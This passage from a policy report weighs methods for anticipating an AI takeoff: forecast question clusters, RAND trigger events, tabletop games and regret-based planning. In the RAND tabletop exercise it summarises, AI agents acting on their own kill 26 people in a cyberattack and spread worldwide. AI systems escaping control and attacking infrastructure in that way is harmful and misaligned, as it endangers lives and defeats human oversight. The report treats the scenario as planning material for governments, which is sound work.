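Using several methods together could reduce these problems. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and advises AI companies not to rely on any single one. It recommends both writing scenarios and collecting expert forecasts. The advice is sensible, but nobody has tested this combination in a takeoff, and there is little evidence for the more specific proposals below.

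### Questions tied to scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, argue that scenarios give too broad a view of the future to act on, while forecasts give too narrow a view. They propose describing several contrasting futures and attaching a cluster of short-term questions to each. Forecasters assign probabilities to the answers, which indicate which future is becoming more likely.

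Each question has to be so precise that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes this test, while "Will I fall in love?" is too vague. For a scenario in which China dominates the world by 2050, Scoblic and Tetlock suggest asking whether China would control a disputed island at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023, and when its international television network would overtake Voice of America in Africa.

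Planners can learn from changes in forecasts before the outcomes are known. If good forecasters raise their probability of China taking Taiwan from 10 to 20 percent, the US Navy has a reason to pay attention that day. One such change is only weak evidence about 2050, but several in the same direction would be a reason to reconsider strategy.

A question helps forecast a takeoff only if a "yes" is more likely in one future than in the other. In an example with invented numbers, a ministry gives a takeoff by 2029 a 25 percent chance. It asks whether, by next June, two independent groups will estimate that AI has tripled the speed of research at some company. Its staff think this has a 60 percent chance of happening if a takeoff is coming and a 20 percent chance if not, so the overall chance is 30 percent (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2). A "yes" would raise the probability of takeoff to 50 percent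 (0.15 ÷ 0.30), and a "no" would lower it to about 14 percent (0.10 ÷ 0.70).

Good evidence supports the forecasting half of the proposal. In a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, Tetlock's best forecasters scored 30 percent better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. But even the best forecasters' predictions become hard to distinguish from guesses when they look three to five years ahead, so the questions have to be short-term.

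Good general forecasters may also underestimate how fast AI will progress. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which superforecasters underestimated gains on AI tests by more than the other groups did. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated the gains. A ministry that wants early warning of a takeoff should probably include AI researchers on its panel.

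### A trial of the idea

Scoblic and Tetlock did not report a trial of question clusters, but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version the same year. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, began with a 2x2 matrix for 2025 that crossed tensions between the United States and China with the fortunes of the American AI industry. They dropped the corner with falling tensions and a declining industry, which experts considered unlikely. The other three became scenarios:

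- Tense Economic-Security Balance, with a booming AI industry and rising tensions
- Virtually Integrated, with a booming industry and falling tensions
- Domestic & Securitized, with a declining industry and rising tensions

The team chose measurable indicators, such as trade between the two countries, and asked a crowd to forecast them. About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, had registered. The team then compared each forecast with a projection of the historical trend. For 2021, the crowd's forecast for trade was $142 billion below the projection. The team divided this gap by the width of the projection's margin of error, $156 billion, to get a score of 0.9. The average score across four measures of tension was 0.6, meaning the crowd expected relations to worsen faster than the trend implied.

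The results favored the two scenarios with rising tensions, and slightly favored the one with a booming industry. By 2025 AI was booming and the two countries were in a tariff war, so the exercise was right on both points. But with only three scenarios, each had a one-in-three chance of coming out ahead by luck.

Averaging all the signs for each scenario would have pointed to the wrong future because of one unusual number. In the middle of the Covid-19 pandemic, the crowd expected far more remote software jobs than the trend implied, and this measure scored 5.2. Growth in remote work was one of the signs of Virtually Integrated, so that scenario would have averaged about 0.9, compared with about 0.3 for Tense Economic-Security Balance. Page and colleagues did not average the signs because they thought they had too few measures and the errors would grow. For AI, a ministry could limit how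 much any single measure counts, so that one spectacular test score couldn't decide the result.

CSET later checked 16 resolved questions and found early signs that a crowd can tell when a trend is about to break. That would be valuable before a takeoff, but some questions stayed open during the period they covered, so a few forecasters may have already seen part of the answer.

Question clusters are also useful only if someone can observe the answers. If a takeoff happened mostly inside one company, public measures such as product releases and job losses might barely change until it was over.

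### RAND's triggers

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in early 2026, recommend naming in advance the events that should make planners reconsider. They give two examples. One is an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks on its own, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either should lead planners to revise any scenario that assumes human-level AI is far away. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND report, under human direction.)

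AI may already have met the software trigger of two working weeks, or about 80 hours. In METR's tests, the length of programming task that AI could complete with a 50% success rate had reached 12 hours by February 2026, after doubling about every three months for nearly two years. At that rate, it would have reached 80 hours in October 2026. At the slower rate that Sarma and colleagues cite, a doubling every seven months, it would do so in September 2027. The trigger doesn't specify how reliable the AI has to be, and requiring a 90% success rate would give a later date.

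It's harder to tell whether AI has met the research trigger. METR's November estimate implies that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. If AI did its share of the work instantly, it would need to do about 41 percent of the work to produce that speedup (1 − 1 ÷ 1.7), which is below the trigger. If it worked five times as fast as people, it would need to do about 51 percent, which is just above the trigger. Both figures ignore the time researchers spend waiting for computing power. The result also depends on what counts as research, because AI would probably write half of all code well before it made half of all decisions about what to study.

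A usable trigger needs a specific measure, a required reliability and someone to decide whether AI has reached the threshold. For example, a ministry could promise that its deputy minister will hold a review within ten days if METR reports that AI succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a person 80 hours.

Sarma and colleagues warn against going further and making the response automatic. AI systems have passed professional examinations and beaten tests designed to last for years, but no single result changed government policy much. People also dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it. These are good reasons not to shut down data centers automatically, but in a takeoff lasting weeks, a ministry might not finish its review. It could agree beforehand on a few small steps that are easy to reverse, such as daily calls with the leading AI companies, and leave the large decisions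 to the review.

Different policies also need different triggers. A model that can help design a dangerous virus is a threat as soon as it exists, so Sarma and colleagues want security measures to be triggered by what AI can do in testing, before any company sells it. Help for workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, but governments have to start much earlier on the laws and computer systems needed to pay it out, because those take years to set up.

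Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if AI transforms the world before 2030. They would rather track many imperfect measures continuously, roughly as financial traders do. AI companies hold the best measures, such as how many experiments AI agents run, but have little reason to share them. The RAND team suggests that companies start recording these figures in a standard format now, so that they could share the data quickly if a crisis made them willing. It also concedes that most of its research agenda would come too late under the shortest timelines.

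### Playing the same story many times

Each play of a tabletop exercise produces one detailed story, and playing it many times from the same starting point produces a range of stories. The largest collection of AI games comes from Intelligence Rising, in which teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

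The researchers describe twelve recurring patterns. Teams stole one another's models or research secrets in nearly every game. Companies told governments that they cared about safety but often neglected it internally. The teams usually split into an American bloc and a Chinese one, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI development but didn't stop it. Good endings almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete, which usually happened only when a government imposed it.

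The range of outcomes in a branching scenario can reveal a questionable assumption in a single narrative. *AI 2027* has one company clearly in front, but in Intelligence Rising several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. A ministry that had prepared for one leader could take this as a reason to plan for three.

Playing more games also makes planners less likely to miss an unusual ending. If an ending occurs in 10 percent of games, the chance of never seeing it is about 66 percent in four games (0.9⁴) but only about 1 percent in 43 (0.9⁴³). The same ending could be much more or less likely in reality, because designers decide what the teams can do.

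Intelligence Rising assumes a race from the start, so it's not surprising that players raced. The twelve patterns also come from what the three lead facilitators remembered when an independent expert questioned them. Two of the game's aims are to explore possible futures and to make people aware of catastrophic risks. A record of how each game ended would be better evidence, and anyone who runs an exercise could keep one.

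The AI Futures Project used its exercises mainly to get ideas for *AI 2027*, but an exercise can unfold very differently from that story. In one, which began much like Plan A, an American president who was unusually worried about AI led an international agreement to pause. The format is slow and depends on quick judgments by whoever runs the game. One person who spent more than six hours on one of the group's exercises felt they learned about as much from a different, 90-minute game.

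RAND has a version that takes two hours and needs no preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario with different players, who included former senior officials, serving civil servants and RAND analysts. The players advise the US president after a cyberattack on cars, drones, robots and power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

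The exercise is a single story about an attack with several possible explanations, and the players have to act before they know which one is true. The players wanted to treat the attack as an act of war and mobilize if China was responsible, to form an international coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and to get China's help within days to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. They thought it would be very hard to prepare for war with China while working closely with it, so their main request was for a faster way to identify the attacker.

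The players also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attackers might have taken over, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The players doubted that the government could currently carry out a targeted shutdown. Four games with changing groups of players can't show that these steps would work, but a government could start on most of them without first agreeing on what the future will look like.

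### Choosing an option by its regret

Robust decision making is a more systematic way to look for such steps. Analysts list the options and use a computer model to test each one in hundreds or thousands of futures that differ in, for example, when a takeoff begins and how long it lasts. They look for an option that does acceptably in nearly all of them, check what its failures have in common, then improve it and test it again.

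Regret is a common measure of how badly an option does in a scenario. It equals the best possible result in that scenario minus the result of the chosen option. If the best option would have scored 70 and the chosen one scored 50, the regret is 20.

The following table uses invented numbers for a health service with three options. Scores run from 0 to 100, with regret in parentheses.

| Option | Plateau | Steady progress | Takeoff | Largest regret |
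|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt AI as usual | 80 (0) | 90 (0) | 10 (60) | 60 |
| Adopt AI but keep backups | 70 (10) | 80 (10) | 50 (20) | 20 |
| Full emergency program | 35 (45) | 50 (40) | 70 (0) | 45 |

A manager who wants to avoid a serious mistake would keep backups, such as paper records and staff who can run the wards without AI. Keeping backups isn't the best option in any of the three futures, but its largest regret is only 20.

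Leaving out the takeoff column changes the choice to adopting AI as usual, because the largest regrets are then 0 for that option, 10 for keeping backups and 45 for the emergency program. The calculation is still correct, but it no longer includes the future in which the backups are worth keeping. A planning team that drops takeoff as implausible has therefore made much of the decision before comparing the options.

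The table also shows how closely people have to agree about the chance of a takeoff to support the same plan. Compared with adopting AI as usual, backups score 10 points lower if there is no takeoff and 40 points higher if there is one, so their average score is higher whenever the chance of takeoff is above 20 percent. Their average is also higher than the emergency program's as long as that chance is below 60 percent. An official who puts the chance at 25 percent and another who puts it at 55 percent can therefore both support the backups.

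When the probability falls outside that range, choosing the smallest regret can be a mistake. If the chance of takeoff were only 1 percent, the rule would still favor backups, although they would do 9.5 points worse on average than adopting AI as usual (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 40). Page and colleagues point out that preparing for every scenario has a cost, and that planners should concentrate on one scenario as it becomes more likely. Question clusters could help planners decide when to do so. If the clusters raised the health service's estimate from 30 to 70 percent, the service would have good reason to switch from backups to the emergency program.

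Regret also depends on which options are being compared. Suppose analysts add a reckless plan that scores 100 in a takeoff and 0 in the other two futures. Nobody would choose it, because its largest regret is 90. But it raises the best possible score in a takeoff from 70 to 100, which increases the largest regret for backups to 50, while the emergency program's stays at 45. The emergency program is now the option with the smallest maximum regret, only because the reckless plan was included. Analysts should remove hopeless options before they calculate regret.

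Sarma and colleagues list investments they expect to be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. For governments, these include technical experts, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for working with other countries. The list is plausible, but nobody has scored it against alternatives as in the table. The European review of scenario studies also found that researchers hadn't checked whether organizations that chose robust strategies did better afterward.

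Planners can also use the method to choose which detailed story to write. If the computer tests showed that backups fail mainly when a takeoff lasts less than two months, the health service could write one long story, with dates, about a six-week takeoff and look for the day on which its plan breaks down. The story would then describe the future most likely to cause trouble for the plan, which may not be the one staff consider most likely.

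### Making a new set in seconds

A computer might be able to produce a new set of scenarios every time conditions change, which a workshop can't do. In October 2026, Abdelwahed and colleagues described Polyscene, a program they had built. It uses automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, and does not rely on a language model. The analyst writes down who the actors are, what each wants, and what each can do under which conditions. The program then finds every outcome the actors could reach within a set number of events and gives one short story for each.

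In a test on past events, the researchers gave the program the relations among six countries as of January 1, 2021, and allowed up to five events. In about eight seconds, it produced eight outcomes, in which five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Over the next five years, three of the 15 pairs exchanged attacks (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and all three were among those five.

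Five pairs picked at random would include all three wars only about 2 percent of the time. But random choice is too weak a baseline, since anyone who followed the news in 2021 knew these countries were hostile. The researchers also built the model after the wars happened, although they set its thresholds for those relations using data from 2020. Some of the stories were wrong even when the outcome was right. In the simplest story about Iran and the United States, Iran attacks first, whereas in 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran retaliated.

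A second test covered disruptions to four shipping routes. The program included the move of container ships away from the Red Sea from December 2023, but missed that several European car factories would then stop production because parts were late. In the model, a stoppage must follow a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from the factory's stock, but the limit was five events. With a higher limit, the program would find longer chains like this but would need more time and memory.

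Neither test was about AI, but the program's speed would be an advantage in a takeoff, because a ministry could update the starting conditions after a major AI release and have new scenarios the same morning. People would still have to write the program's model first, which takes far longer, and then expand its five-event stories enough to test a plan. The program also can't include an event that nobody has described to it. When drought restricted the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some of its cargo across Panama by train. The program could not suggest this because its model had no railway. A model of an AI race would probably include stolen research and chip bans, since planners already worry about those, but it would leave out a new training method unless somebody had added one.
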